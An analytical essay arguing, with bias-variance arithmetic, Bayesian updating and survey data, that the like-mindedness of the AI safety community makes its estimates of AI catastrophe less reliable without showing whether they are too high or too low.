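# Why correlated error does not show whether a like-minded community overestimates or underestimates AI risk

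## The inference from like-mindedness to exaggerated risk

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence have estimated the probability that it will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, informally called p(doom). They should state the period their estimate covers, but often don't. The estimates differ enormously. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, at effectively zero.

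Many of the high numbers come from the AI safety community, meaning here the researchers, funders, writers and campaigners who work to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. A common reply is that these people think alike, and that their numbers are therefore too high. Written out in steps, the reply looks like this:

1. Members of the AI safety community share a background, a reading list and a set of assumptions.
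2. People who share these things make correlated errors: when one is wrong, the others tend to be wrong on the same side.
3. So the community is wrong about AI risk.
4. So the community overestimates AI risk.

Line 1 is a sociological claim with enough evidence behind it to grant for the sake of argument. Line 2 is close to common sense. Line 3 is slightly too strong, since people who would err together may not have erred at all. Read charitably, it means that the community's estimate could be badly off and that agreement among its members does little to rule this out. Line 4 is the step to test, because it adds that the estimate is too high, and nothing in the first three lines indicates the direction of the error.

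Careful critics add premises to the four-line argument. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the safety community "a bit insular" and compare it to an echo chamber. They also argue that people who already believe in AI's power are more likely to enter the field, and that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. If true, these two claims would give a reason to expect overestimates, but each needs its own evidence. In a footnote, they grant that forecasters might also underestimate the risk. They set that possibility aside because advocates use high estimates to justify restrictions on freedom, which they say puts the burden of proof on those who give high estimates. That is a sensible rule about who has to argue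 first in a policy debate, but it isn't evidence about which way the estimates err.

Other critics point to the same like-mindedness but worry about what the community fails to see. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* warns of a bubble in which people mistake groupthink for truth and research concentrates on a few favoured ideas. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, collect the complaints of researchers who work on present harms such as discrimination. One complaint is that the safety community consists mostly of highly educated, fairly affluent, secular white men, who overlook how technology affects society. What the community misses could just as easily be a danger as a reason for reassurance.

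### Who the community is, and how alike its views are

"AI safety" can mean any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this wide sense fits poorly with how people in the field think and talk. Critics have a narrower group in mind. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study led by Shazeda Ahmed, describes an "epistemic community", a group with common values and common ways of producing knowledge. It grew out of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources), longtermism (which gives great moral weight to future generations) and the study of threats to humanity's survival. Ahmed and her colleagues trace how web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold the group together.

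The field's social ties are close. According to Transformer, many prominent researchers credit their choice of career to the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The field is concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, where colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. A few donors fund much of the work. Since January 2024, the largest of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this.

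Common friends and funders do not prove common beliefs, but there is some direct evidence on beliefs as well. Field asked 111 people with machine-learning training or experience to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average answers differed sharply by occupation on some statements and hardly at all on others:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
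|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Every one of the safety researchers' averages is a multiple of one seventh, so probably only seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, to which Field also belonged. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from line 1.

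In Field's data, however, the sceptical answers also cluster. Respondents who thought the risks overstated also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own and that people can simply switch them off. If clustering showed that a group overestimates the risk, then people who think the risk is small would be overestimating it too, and no critic believes that.

The community also disagrees more about the size of the risk than its reputation suggests. Before a 2026 meeting of leading figures in the field, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports 59 answers, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half runs from 14% to 50%, and the whole range from 5% to 95%. One commenter objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their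 agreement with one cluster of ideas, and an organiser replied that this was fair for an event about existential risk. Another listed several clusters outside it, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. So the members seem to agree that the risk is large enough to work on, but to disagree a good deal about how large it is.

### Shared error, bias and variance

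A kitchen scale is enough to explain the terms. Three flatmates weigh the same parcel on the scale they share. The parcel weighs 1,000 grams, and they read 1,038, 1,040 and 1,042. An error is an estimate minus the right value, so their errors are +38, +40 and +42. The 40 grams they have in common are the shared error, and it comes from the scale. The odd two grams either way come from how each of them read the dial. In symbols, the error of person *i* is

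*e*ᵢ = *s* + *u*ᵢ

where *s* is the shared error and *u*ᵢ is the person's own. Averaging over more flatmates shrinks the second part and leaves the first untouched. Errors with a shared part like this are correlated: they tend to fall on the same side.

Bias and variance are properties of a measurement method, defined by imagining the method repeated many times. Suppose a thousand households each buy one scale from the same factory to weigh parcels. If the factory's scales read 40 grams too heavy on average, the method has an upward bias of 40 grams. If half of them read 40 grams too heavy and half 40 grams too light, the bias is zero, but the variance, which measures how widely errors scatter around their average, is large. Within each household, the readings still agree closely because they all come from the same scale.

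If we know only that three flatmates weighed a parcel on the same scale, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, but we can't tell whether the parcel is lighter or heavier than they think. Similarly, the AI safety community draws on the same books, arguments and assumptions, which makes its agreement about AI risk weak evidence but doesn't show whether its estimate is too high or too low.

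### A benchmark for an event that has not happened

The visitor can weigh the parcel again at the post office, but nobody can check an estimate of AI risk this way, because the catastrophe has not happened and, if it does, may well happen only once.

Waiting for the outcome would not help much either. If humanity is still here in 2100, that will be the result considered more likely by people who gave extinction a 0.38%, 3% or even 30% chance. Measured against the outcome, all of them will have overestimated the risk, including anyone who weighed the evidence perfectly. Similarly, someone who gives a one in six chance of rolling a six has made no mistake when a three comes up. The estimate for the die can be tested by rolling it many times, which isn't possible for humanity's survival to 2100.

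A habit of exaggerating remote risks could go undetected in any track record on other questions that a human will ever have. AI as Normal Technology illustrates this with a thought experiment about two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never gives a figure below 1% and so exaggerates the probability of every very rare event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead.

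The benchmark therefore has to be the well-founded estimate, which is the probability supported by the evidence available at the time, rather than the outcome. An estimate above it is an overestimate, with a positive error, and one below it is an underestimate, with a negative error. The well-founded estimate changes with new evidence, and arguments about AI risk are largely about what it should be. The evidence may only narrow it to a range. But anyone who says that the community exaggerates the risk is already relying on some such benchmark, because an estimate can only be too high relative to something else.

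Narayanan and Kapoor criticize published estimates of the risk of extinction from AI as guesses, because there is no reference class (no set of similar past events from which to take a frequency) and no theory from which to calculate a probability. Taken strictly, this would mean there is no correct probability for a guess to exceed. Yet they write that the figures they trust most, those of superforecasters (generalist forecasters chosen for their accuracy on short-range questions), "may be vast overestimates, and we just can't know for sure". A reader replied beneath the essay that the uncertainty applies in both directions. That seems right, because if we cannot know, the figures may also be vast underestimates.

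### Measuring error in powers of ten

Percentages are awkward for measuring errors of this kind. Moving from 0.1% to 1% adds less than one percentage point but makes the risk ten times as large. Multiplying 20% by ten gives 200%, which is impossible for a probability. Odds avoid both problems. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9.

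Odds can grow or shrink tenfold without limit, and each tenfold step is one power of ten. An estimate with odds ten times too high has an error of +1, and one with odds ten times too low has an error of −1. Formally, the error is the base-10 logarithm of the estimate's odds minus that of the well-founded estimate's odds. Here is what one power of ten does to three different starting points:

| Well-founded estimate | Odds | Odds ten times too low | Odds ten times too high |
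|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 1.1% | 53% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 9.1% | 91% |

The scale makes some disagreements look smaller than they sound. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys authors at the main machine-learning venues, put a similar question about extinction or lasting disempowerment to this wider population at the end of 2024. The median answer, as reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), was 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. The safety leaders' median of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. The odds differ by a factor of three, or about half a power of ten. (The comparison is rough, because the safety leaders had a deadline of 2100 and only about one in ten of the invited authors replied.)

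### Unreliable, biased, biased upward

Critics often conflate three complaints about a like-minded community. The first is that the community is unreliable, meaning that its risk estimate may be far from the well-founded estimate in either direction. The second is that it is biased, meaning that its way of forming estimates would, over many repetitions, miss in one direction on average. The third is that it is biased upward, meaning that those estimates would be too high on average.

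The head of alignment science at Anthropic posted that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that no data support such figures. If she is right, his estimate deserves little trust, but so would an estimate of 0.1% from someone with equally little data. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same objection in their essay's title and opening, and only later argue that the estimates are inflated. That later claim needs separate support, because a lack of data is not a reason to think the estimates are too high.

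The gap between groups of forecasters illustrates the difference. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest held in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained alive, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the organisers. The experts disagreed even more among themselves, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.

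Both groups had access to much the same evidence, so at most one of the two medians can match the well-founded estimate. The medians are 0.9 powers of ten apart, so at least one must miss that estimate by 0.45 powers of ten or more. The gap does not show which group is wrong or in which direction. If the evidence supports 3%, the superforecasters are too low; if it supports 0.38%, the experts are too high. At about 1%, the experts are too high and the superforecasters too low by about the same factor. At 10%, both groups underestimate the risk, and at 0.01%, both overestimate it.

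## Correlated error raises variance and leaves the sign open

The error *s* that the flatmates shared can have two sources. One is the average error *m* of the factory's scales, and the other is the amount *g* by which their own scale's error differs from that average, so *s* = *m* + *g*. If the factory's scales read 40 grams too heavy on average and one household's scale reads 43 grams too heavy, *m* is 40 grams and *g* is 3 grams.

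For estimates of AI risk, *m* is a general bias that people would bring to the question whichever group they belonged to. A habit of never giving a figure below 1% would be an example. The other part, *g*, is what one community adds through its own books, founders and ways of thinking. If *t* is the well-founded estimate, person *i* gives the estimate

*x*ᵢ = *t* + *m* + *g* + *u*ᵢ

where *u*ᵢ is again the person's own error and every term is on the scale of powers of ten. To get the error of the group's average, add up the estimates, divide by the number of people *n* and subtract *t*. All members have the same *m* and the same *g*, so these pass through the averaging unchanged:

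error of the group = *m* + *g* + (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*

Now imagine many groups forming in the same way. Across them, *g* and *u* average zero, because *m* already contains any general tendency to one side. The group's error therefore averages *m*. As for its variance, *m* is a constant and adds nothing, while *g* adds its full variance. The individual errors are independent of each other, and averaging *n* independent errors divides their variance by *n*. So:

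average error = *m*

variance of the error = var(*g*) + var(*u*)/*n*

Like-mindedness makes var(*g*) a larger part of each person's error, which raises the variance of the group's error. But var(*g*) does not appear in the average error, so a more like-minded group is no more likely to overestimate the risk than to underestimate it.

### A hundred people who think alike

Suppose 100 people each make an error with a standard deviation of one power of ten, and the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.6. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and roughly the size of a typical error.) In this model the correlation is the shared fraction of a person's variance, so var(*g*) is 0.6 and var(*u*) is 0.4. The variance of the group's error is 0.6 + 0.4/100 = 0.604, and its standard deviation is 0.78. If the errors were independent, the variance would be 1/100 and the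 standard deviation 0.1.

Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 10%, there is no general bias, and the errors follow a bell curve. About two times in three, the independent hundred would give a figure between 8% and 12%, and the correlated hundred would give one between 2% and 40%. The correlated hundred would have about one chance in ten of giving 53% or more, and the same chance of giving 1.1% or less.

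In both cases the chance of overestimating is exactly one half, even though correlation makes the typical error almost eight times as large on the scale of powers of ten. The chance is one half because the bell curve is symmetric. If shared errors were usually small and positive but occasionally huge and negative, they could average zero and still be positive most of the time. But someone would have to show that shared errors follow this lopsided pattern, since a group's like-mindedness doesn't show it.

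Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as some smaller number of independent ones. With *n* people and a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

which comes to 1.7 for 100 people at a correlation of 0.6. Adding members barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ. So a hundred like-minded people who agree about AI risk provide about as much evidence as two people who reached their views separately, or slightly less.

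The 0.6 is an assumption, though not an extreme one. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites a correlation of 0.60 among thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast how many pages the magazine would sell. For other fields, it cites figures from 0.76 in medicine to 0.97 in sports forecasting. But these are correlations between judgements. Two good doctors will agree about most patients because both are right, so their errors might be much less correlated than their diagnoses.

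The assumed individual scatter is easier to check. In the survey of safety leaders, the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. That range spans 0.79 powers of ten in odds, which on a bell curve corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.58, close to the 0.63 used for the individual part in the worked example. Averaged over 59 people, scatter of this size would move the group's figure by less than a tenth of a power of ten, so if the leaders' average is badly wrong, the cause is almost certainly something they have in common.

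### The same correlation can go with errors in both directions

Measuring the correlation between errors requires many questions with known answers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 language models 529 such questions and collected 2.5 million answers. The questions were Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They measured errors in powers of ten and split each error, as above, into the model's overall bias, a part common to all its answers on one question, and a remainder.

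Errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty answers from different models counted as 1.65 independent ones. For answers from the same model, the correlation was 0.91. Averaging thirty answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased and independent on each question, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

What makes the experiment useful here is that the direction of the shared errors changed from question to question. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, with the crossover at about two million. An observer who knew only that the models made the same mistakes could not have told whether a given answer was too high or too low. (This tendency accounts for only about a sixth of the shared part, so knowing the size of a quantity would not have settled the matter either.)

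Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the models read each other's answers and revise their own. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team had fallen by 93%, but the shared part of the error had hardly changed, so the teams were about as wrong as before. These are language models, so the numbers don't apply to human communities, but the arithmetic of averaging is the same for both.

Correlation has a similar effect on groups that vote on yes-or-no questions. *Odds Law* (2026) considers voters who share training, methods or blind spots. If these shared factors can push the whole committee's accuracy below that of a coin toss, some risk of error remains however many voters join. If they only add noise and never push accuracy that low, the majority still converges on the truth, but more slowly, so correlated error doesn't necessarily leave a group wrong.

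In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models gave about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were right on 29% of the items. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5%), where independent errors would have produced fewer than one on average. The correlation made both unanimous success and unanimous failure more common. The unanimous failures had a slant, since about half of them came from seeing contradictions where there were none. But finding this slant required an answer key, because the judges' agreement alone would not have revealed it.

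### Correlation makes a known bias harder to see

Critics often say both that the AI safety community is like-minded and that people who think about AI risk tend to exaggerate it. In one important respect, each complaint weakens the other.

Suppose there is a general upward bias of *m* = +0.2, which would turn a well-founded 10% into 15%. In the independent group of 100, the error averages +0.2 with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Zero is two standard deviations below the average, so the group has a 98% probability of overestimating. In the correlated group, the error has the same average but a standard deviation of 0.78. Zero is only about a quarter of a standard deviation below the average, so the probability of overestimating is only 60%.

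| Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent people | Standard deviation of the group's error | Chance of overestimating if *m* = 0 | Chance of overestimating if *m* = +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.10 | 50% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 0.33 | 50% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.55 | 50% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.78 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.95 | 50% | 58% |

A single person with the same bias would overestimate with a probability of 58%, so the direction of error is hardly more predictable for a hundred people at a correlation of 0.6 than for one. Averaging reveals a general bias only if it removes the other errors. In a diverse group it leaves almost nothing but the bias, while in a like-minded group it also leaves a shared error, which may be much larger than the bias and may point the other way.

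So a critic who has good evidence of an upward bias does not strengthen the case by adding that the community thinks alike. The average overestimate is the same in every row of the last column, but confidence that this particular community overestimates should fall as the correlation rises. At a correlation of 0.6, the critic could be 90% sure of an overestimate only if the bias were as large as a factor of ten. Evidence for a bias that large would have to come from something other than the community's like-mindedness.

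The table assumes that diversity does not change the general bias, which may not be true. According to *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023), a study of how to combine the predictions of several models, averaging models of the same kind does not change their bias, but when the models are of sufficiently different kinds, their biases partly cancel. If people from different traditions have opposite biases about AI, a mixed group would have a smaller *m* and be more accurate, but the direction of its remaining error would be harder to guess than the 98% figure implies.

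### Why squared errors cannot show a direction

Much of the case for diverse groups rests on a result that the social scientist Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the group = average squared error of its members − diversity

Diversity here means the average squared difference between the members' estimates and the group's mean. The proof splits each member's error into the group's error plus that member's difference from the group's mean. Squaring this sum gives the two squares and a cross term, and the cross terms add up to zero across members because differences from a mean always do.

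Here is the theorem for three groups of three people, who are estimating a quantity whose true value is 10:

| Estimates | Group's mean | Group's error | Squared group error | Average squared individual error | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 15, 16 | 15 | +5 | 25 | 25.67 | 0.67 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 5 | −5 | 25 | 25.67 | 0.67 |
| 4, 10, 16 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |

The people in the last row are individually about as inaccurate as the others, but their diversity makes their errors cancel, so their mean is exactly right. The like-minded groups in the first two rows both miss by 5, the first too high and the second too low, yet every term of the theorem is the same for both. Someone who knew all three terms would therefore know the size of the error but not its direction.

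The theorem also doesn't show that a like-minded group is less accurate than a diverse one, because a group's accuracy partly depends on how accurate its members are. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticizes a related and better-known claim, that diversity trumps ability, and argues that ability matters much more under realistic assumptions. By the variance formula, a group of 100 whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 does roughly as well as one with a correlation of 0.3 if its members' typical errors are about 30% smaller. Members of the AI safety community may or may not be that much better than other people at judging AI risk, but their like-mindedness doesn't rule it out.

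The theorem concerns a single group. A second formula, the bias-variance-covariance decomposition, gives the squared error that one should expect on average over many possible groups:

expected squared error = bias² + variance/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × covariance

The variance measures how much one person's error varies, and the covariance measures how far two people's errors move together. With the numbers used above and a bias of +0.2, the three terms are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.594, so the covariance makes up more than nine tenths of the total of 0.644. A bias of −0.2 gives the same three terms. Unlike the other two terms, the covariance can be negative, but its sign shows only whether two people tend to err on the same side, and it is positive whether they both overestimate or both underestimate.

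*Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles* (Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo, 2005) traces the formula in machine learning to a 1996 paper by Ueda and Nakano, but notes that Harry Markowitz had published an equivalent in 1952 in his work on investment. An investor who buys a hundred shares that rise and fall together has hardly reduced the portfolio's risk, but the correlation doesn't show whether the portfolio will rise or fall.

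### The target seen from behind

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise*, illustrates the difference with four teams at a shooting range. Each team has five people who share one rifle and fire one shot each. Team A's shots form a tight cluster on the bull's-eye. Team B's form an equally tight cluster away from it, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. Team C's are scattered around the bull's-eye, and Team D's are scattered and off to one side.

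From behind the targets, the holes are visible but the bull's-eye isn't. Anyone can still see that C and D scatter their shots while A and B don't, but nobody can tell whether A or B has the bent sight, or which way it is bent.

The answers of the 59 safety leaders show how much the leaders differ from each other, but not how far the group as a whole is from the well-founded estimate, or whether it is above or below it.

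The diversity term in Page's theorem has the same limitation, because one can calculate it without knowing the right answer. For probabilities, this holds only if one uses a suitable average. Wood and colleagues show that, under a standard score for probability forecasts, this means averaging the logarithms of the odds, which is equivalent to averaging in powers of ten. Estimates of 70% and 97% then combine to about 90%, whereas their plain average is 83.5%.

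Kahneman and his co-authors call the displacement of Team B's cluster a "bias". In this report it is a "shared error", the term Sibony and Sunstein use for a displaced cluster in *Noise*, Next Big Idea Club's summary of their book.

### There is only one AI safety community

A reader may object that there is only one AI safety community, not "many groups" to average over. Its shared error, whatever it is, is already fixed, so it seems odd to say that the error has a large variance.

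The objection is right about the error itself, which is fixed, like the fault in the flatmates' scale. But until the flatmates take their parcel to the post office, they don't know whether the scale reads too heavy or too light, or by how much. The variance describes that uncertainty. Likewise, var(*g*) describes uncertainty about which shared error the AI safety community has. The 60% in the table is therefore a degree of confidence, not a frequency that anyone could observe.

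*Diversity Creation Methods* (Brown, Wyatt and colleagues, 2004) explains that the two formulas differ on this point. The diversity prediction theorem holds for one actual group and the answers it gave, while the bias-variance-covariance decomposition averages over groups that might have existed instead. Fortuna and Bertalanič could estimate such an average because they had hundreds of questions. On any single question, the shared error of each of their models was also a constant.

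Defining a variance for error about AI risk requires choosing which cases it covers. They could be other communities that might have formed around different founding texts, or the same community's estimates of other dangers. These choices may well give different variances, most of which nobody has measured. So 0.78 illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't estimate how wrong the AI safety community is. Whether or not the variance is known, a critic can't use it to infer that the community overestimates the risk rather than underestimates it.

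The objection does bring out an assumption in the worked example. Setting *m* to zero is not a discovery about the AI safety community. It is how someone reasons who has no information about which way the community errs, and someone with such information should reason differently. Like-mindedness itself would count as information about direction only if it were more common in communities that overestimate the dangers they study than in communities that underestimate them. A complacent profession can be just as like-minded as an alarmed one. (A sceptic whose own estimate is low has a reason to discount an unreliable high figure, but then the direction comes from the sceptic's estimate.)

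A critic might instead know something about the shared error itself. If everyone in the community relies on the same argument and the critic finds that one of its premises is wrong, the critic may be able to tell that the community's estimate is too high, because the risk is lower without that premise. The faulty premise would be just as good a reason to think so if the members had nothing else in common.

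## When larger error does imply a direction

People who learn that a source is less reliable than they thought should rely on it less, which moves them back toward what they believed before. If their earlier estimate was lower than the source's, their new estimate should fall. So a critic can accept that correlated errors have no built-in direction and still argue that a community's like-mindedness is a reason to lower one's estimate of AI risk. This argument is correct for readers whose earlier estimate was lower than the community's.

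### Two readers of the same estimate

Suppose the AI safety community puts the odds of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1 to 10 (a probability of about 9%), or −1 in powers of ten. Before hearing this figure, a sceptic thinks the well-founded estimate is probably around 1 to 1,000, or −3, with a standard deviation of one power of ten. This starting view is called a prior.

If both the prior and the community's error follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives the sceptic's new estimate as an average of the two figures, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

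new estimate = (*x*/*v* + *μ*/*τ*²) / (1/*v* + 1/*τ*²)

Here *x* is the community's figure, *v* is its error variance, *μ* is the centre of the prior, and *τ*² is the prior's variance. For a hundred people whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, *v* was 0.604. The community's figure then gets 62.3% of the weight and the prior 37.7%, so the sceptic's new estimate is 0.623 × (−1) + 0.377 × (−3) = −1.75, or about 1.7%. If the hundred people's errors were independent, *v* would be 0.01, the community's figure would get 99% of the weight, and the sceptic's new estimate would be 8.7%.

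For the sceptic, then, the community's like-mindedness makes a difference of a factor of five. But a worried reader who starts from even odds moves the other way:

| Centre of the reader's prior | New estimate if errors are independent | New estimate if errors have a correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 (0.1%) | 8.7% | 1.7% |
| 1 to 100 (1%) | 8.9% | 4.0% |
| 1 to 10 (9%) | 9.1% | 9.1% |
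| 1 to 1 (50%) | 9.3% | 19% |

The sceptic now thinks the community's 9% is too high, and the worried reader thinks it is too low. They agree on how unreliable the community is and disagree only because they started with different estimates of the risk.

Before hearing the community's figure, the sceptic is 98% sure that the well-founded estimate is below 9%. Hearing 9% from the independent hundred would lower this to 58%, while hearing it from the correlated hundred lowers it only to 89%. So for the same figure, a sceptic should be more confident that a community overestimates the risk if it is like-minded than if it is diverse. But that confidence comes from the sceptic's prior, and the community's figure reduces it in both cases. The worried reader starts 84% sure that the well-founded estimate is above 9%, and this falls to 54% after hearing 9% from the independent hundred or 73% after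 hearing it from the correlated hundred.

### Why an unbiased estimate can still need adjusting

An unbiased estimate can still need correcting in a particular direction. Holden Karnofsky argued this in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. He was criticizing donors who took a rough estimate of a charity's impact at face value on the grounds that it was as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. He asked Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, to work out the mathematics, which produced the weighted average used above.

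The donors overlooked that errors which cancel out across all estimates do not cancel out among the unusually high ones. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord gave the example of someone who scores 150 on an IQ test. The average is 100, so one should expect a lower score on a second test, because a result that far above average is probably partly due to luck. Ord added that he would adjust an estimate upward if it were below average.

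Karnofsky also described how a beer-rating site handles the problem. Its formula in effect averages a beer's real reviews with ten imaginary ones at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with a hundred five-star reviews gets about 4.9. If the reviewers' errors had a correlation of 0.6, the hundred reviewers would count as only 1.7 independent ones, and the rating should be about 3.9. If the same reviewers all gave one star, the rating should be about 3.3 instead of 1.2. Discounting for correlation moves both ratings toward the site's average, which lowers the good one and raises the bad one.

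The site can calculate its average because it has millions of reviews. Karnofsky pointed out that finding an average is harder for charities, because the right comparison for a deworming charity could be other deworming charities, health charities, or charities in general, and GiveWell had figures for none of these. Choosing a comparison is harder still for AI catastrophe. Someone who compares AI with earlier technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, will start with a low estimate of the risk, while someone who compares it with the arrival of a more capable species may start with a much higher one.

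The result also depends on how sure readers are of their prior. If the sceptic's standard deviation were two powers of ten instead of one, the community's 9% would bring the new estimate to 5.2% rather than 1.7%. Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much such results can depend on the assumed spread. He took a published estimate of $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5%. The typical charity then needs about $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95% of charities span four powers of ten in cost-effectiveness, but about $260 if they span only one.

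If a sceptic's low prior comes from colleagues who share the same assumptions, their agreement is no better protected against a shared error than the AI safety community's. The sceptic should then widen the prior, which gives the community's estimate more weight.

Discounting can also overcorrect. Karnofsky's correction applies to raw estimates, which leave out prior knowledge about similar cases. But someone who gives a 9% chance of catastrophe may have started from a low prior and moved up after studying the arguments. A reader who shares that prior and applies it to the 9% would count it twice. Readers therefore need to know whether the community's figure already includes a prior before they discount it, and published values of p(doom) rarely make this clear.

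### Choosing the highest of several estimates

The checkout queue that looks fastest tends to be slower than expected, since people choose it partly because they have misjudged it (*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, 2019). Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and worked out a simple case. Three options are all worth exactly zero, and each has an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will expect 0.85 on average and get zero. The upward bias comes from choosing the highest estimate.

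Here larger errors really do lead to larger overestimates. Suppose a group estimates three dangers that have the same well-founded odds, and its error on one danger is independent of its errors on the others. If the group is the correlated hundred, with a standard deviation of 0.78, the highest of its three estimates will be too high by 0.66 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 4.6 in odds. For the independent hundred, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the factor is only 1.2. (The chance that the highest estimate is too high is seven in eight for both groups, because it fails to be too high only if all three errors are negative.)

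If people settled on AI because its estimated risk was higher than those of pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers, like-mindedness would be a reason to expect a larger overestimate. The size of the increase depends on how far apart the true risks are. In a correction published in 2007, Smith and Winkler reported that a simulation error had led them to understate the effect. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment (the amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value) is 0.54, not the 0.22 they first reported. At three standard deviations, it is only 0.07.

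For the correlated hundred, three standard deviations are 2.3 powers of ten, so each danger would have about 200 times the odds of the next, and the highest estimate would be too high by only about 13% on average. The optimizer's curse would therefore matter a great deal if AI is one of several similar dangers and very little if it is by far the largest. People who disagree about AI risk disagree about which of these is true. The curse also works in reverse, so an official who collects several assessments of one danger and adopts the most reassuring will tend to underestimate it.

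Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior for the true values before ranking the results. This removes the expected disappointment if the prior is right. Companies that run many similar experiments can estimate a prior from past results. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a correction of this kind at Meta and report that it reduced bias even when some of its assumptions failed. People estimating AI risk can't get a prior this way because they have no collection of past AI catastrophes to use.

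The guarantee no longer holds if the prior is wrong, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), an essay about choosing between charities, is more pessimistic about Bayesian remedies. According to its author's summary, they are often unrealistic when people poorly understand the uncertainty they face, and forcing all uncertainty into precise probabilities is a mistake. If that is right, it weakens the sceptic's calculation as much as the community's, because a reader who can't defend a prior can't say how far to adjust an estimate or in which direction.

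### Noise on a scale that stops at 0% and 100%

Unreliability can also imply a direction without depending on the reader's prior in the same way. Suppose the well-founded estimate is 1%, and a group's shared error is equally likely to make its odds ten times too high or ten times too low. The group will report either 9.2% or 0.1%, which average 4.6%. The expected report is therefore more than four times the well-founded estimate, even though the group is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the risk.

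The reason is that a probability of 1% has very little room below it. The overestimate is 8.2 percentage points too high, while the underestimate is only 0.9 points too low. Close to 100%, there is little room above, and the effect reverses:

| Well-founded estimate | Report if odds are ten times too low | Report if odds are ten times too high | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.2% | 4.6% |
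| 10% | 1.1% | 53% | 27% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 91% | 50% |
| 90% | 47% | 98.9% | 73% |
| 99% | 91% | 99.9% | 95% |

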